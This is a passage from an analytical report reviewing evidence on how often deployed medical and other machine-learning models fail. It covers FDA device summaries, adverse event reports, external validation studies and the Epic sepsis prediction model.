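Outsiders could look for data problems if manufacturers published who was in their data, but Lin and colleagues found that 660 of 691 public summaries (95.5%) didn't report the demographics of the people studied. This figure seems to concern race and ethnicity in particular, because 49 summaries compared performance by sex but only 31 counted as reporting demographics. Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 145 of 903 devices and on age subgroups for 117.

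In Lin's data, 19% of summaries from 2021 onwards assessed performance by group, up from 2.5% of earlier ones. When a figure is missing, doctors can't compare the people in the study with their own patients. The data may still have been representative, since a public summary may omit details that the FDA received.

Evidence on whether devices improve patients' health is even scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial. Three of the 34 trials had a main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

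These numbers are probably too low. The search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it would have missed trials that weren't in them. Windecker and colleagues counted 53 prospective studies, 12 of them randomised, in a smaller set of 903 devices, but that is still only 6%.

Adverse event reports might reveal failures that never lead to a recall. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its breakdown the four most common product types account for only 82%.

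None of the reports recorded where the event happened, and about a third lacked a date, so an investigator couldn't tell whether a device's errors clustered in one hospital or began after a change in its patients. The classifications are also unreliable, since both reports filed as deaths described deaths with no apparent connection to the device.

The number of reports is a poor measure of a device's risk because nobody knows how often people used the device. Babic and colleagues add that a manufacturer with many reports may simply be more careful about filing them.

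More fundamentally, the system collects reports of individual events, but many model failures are visible only in groups of patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The device is badly miscalibrated, but someone treating one patient at a time would have no event to report. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on substantial changes in their training data or in the conditions of use.

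### Tests at other hospitals

External validation directly measures how much accuracy a model loses on outside data, although most of the models in these studies are research models, not products in use. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of algorithms that read medical images. Over 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives the cut-off for a substantial loss as 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

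The 80% is less alarming than it looks, because chance alone would make about half of the algorithms score lower on the outside data even if the hospitals did not differ. Researchers also tend to publish the version of a model that did best on their own data, and part of its success may be luck that won't recur elsewhere. The 24% is more informative because chance is less likely to produce such large losses, unless the test sets are small.

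A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reports similar results. In the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, external performance was on average 6% lower than internal performance, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The loss exceeded 10% in 17 studies (22%). The two reviews cover the same field and may share some studies, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent reviews.

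Results from other fields vary just as much. The examples below come from three recent reviews: *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026); *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*; and *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, which covers an eye cancer.

| Task | Measure | Internal test | Separate data |
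|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked heart artery, from an ECG | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Narrowed heart arteries, from an exercise ECG | Sensitivity | 93.6% | 64.6% |
| Parkinson's disease, from speech | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Parkinson's disease, from brain scans | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Eye melanoma | AUROC | 0.864 | 0.931 |

The model for blocked arteries lost some accuracy but still did better than doctors reading the same kind of recording, who scored 0.80. The exercise ECG model missed far more disease on separate data, while its false-alarm rate stayed about the same. Those data covered only 91 patients, so it is uncertain how much worse the model did. Choi and colleagues list several possible causes, including a small training set from one hospital and a later study period, but say the study can't separate their effects.

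A higher score on outside data doesn't prove that a model is robust either. The eye melanoma model may have scored higher because its second group of patients developed cancer at a different rate. In another study from the same review, the AUROC rose slightly on outside data but calibration was poor, as with the thyroid-cancer model.

Averages can hide this variation. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 0.92 in 20 studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in nine with external ones. The two averages come from different models, so the small difference doesn't show that models keep their sensitivity when tested externally. In external tests, a new study's sensitivity would be expected to fall between 0.32 and 0.99.

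### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), one of several independent tests, evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, as Abulibdeh and colleagues recount.

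In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected to the company's label, which defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals assign those codes to get paid, so the codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model may have been detecting their suspicion.

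The sepsis model's performance also varied by hospital. Its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A count of failed models would therefore include it only once, regardless of how many hospitals it failed at, which is unknown.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, a clinical definition of sepsis and data from each customer's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

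| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the second scored higher at every site. Each hospital still needs its own test because the thresholds differ. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

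The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period, so Wong and colleagues left these patients out. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

Alerts from the new version reached doctors and may have prompted them to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis. That would make some predictions come true. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

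In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors its scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The predictions were identical each time, so the choice of definition alone changed the AUROC by up to 0.09.

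At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, about 11% of flagged patients had sepsis by the definition used in training. The AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89 before doctors had ordered the first lactic acid test, a step that often means they suspect sepsis. The model is therefore less helpful when doctors most need a warning.

Dutta and colleagues also tracked the model's performance week by week in a real hospital system and detected no drift in five and a half months, even though its training data had ended nearly ten months before the test began.

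The second version changed the algorithm, the label and the source of the training data together, so the studies can't show which change helped most. All of these hospitals had trained or tuned the model on their own patients, and its performance without that step is unknown. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first despite its bad results in independent tests.

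### Evidence from outside medicine

Surveys of faulty tests in security research don't show how often deployed detectors fail. Arp and colleagues counted faults in published experiments, not in detectors in use, and a detector can work even if its developers tested it badly.

In finance, the loan study by Rahman and Tabassum and the one using Monedo's applicants help explain how credit models fail, but neither shows how many have failed. A bank has little reason to publish a list of its failed models, since the list would interest its competitors and regulators.

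Amsterdam's Smart Check and the British police face search are among the individual cases from public services. Both are well documented because a city released its code or a government commissioned a test, which few organisations do. Calculating a failure rate requires a list of deployed models, which the Dutch government's Algorithm Register could in principle provide. But its entry for Smart Check omits the disappointing pilot, so a count based on the register alone would miss a known failure.

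### What range the evidence permits

Publication bias could push the figures in either direction. Companies have little to gain from publishing a failure. Of the 34 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to trials, only 12 had posted results, and industry sponsored 32 of the trials. But researchers and journalists look for striking failures, and a model that works attracts less attention than one that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases.

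Unrecorded failures can only make the true number of failures higher than the recorded one. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors stop looking at because they find it useless. Nobody files a report, because uselessness isn't a malfunction. Other failures stay hidden because nobody learns the outcome, as when a lender rejects someone who would have repaid.

Recall rates include failures unrelated to training data, such as flat batteries and cracked handles, and leave out models that lose accuracy without anyone noticing. They therefore set neither a minimum nor a maximum for failures caused by data.

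*Radiology artificial intelligence* covered roughly 540 studies, of which only 77 allowed a comparison between internal and external results. Seventeen of those showed a loss of more than 10%. The share across all the studies could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other models would have lost that much, to 89%, if all of them would have. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the untested models. If they resemble the tested ones, the share is 22%, but researchers may be more willing to run an external test when they expect their model to pass.

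Models commonly lose some accuracy at a new hospital, and between a fifth and a quarter of published radiology models tested on outside data had a large loss. The evidence doesn't support any single failure rate for deployed models in general. Claims that nine in ten models fail, or that a model works if it isn't among the 5% recalled, go well beyond the evidence.
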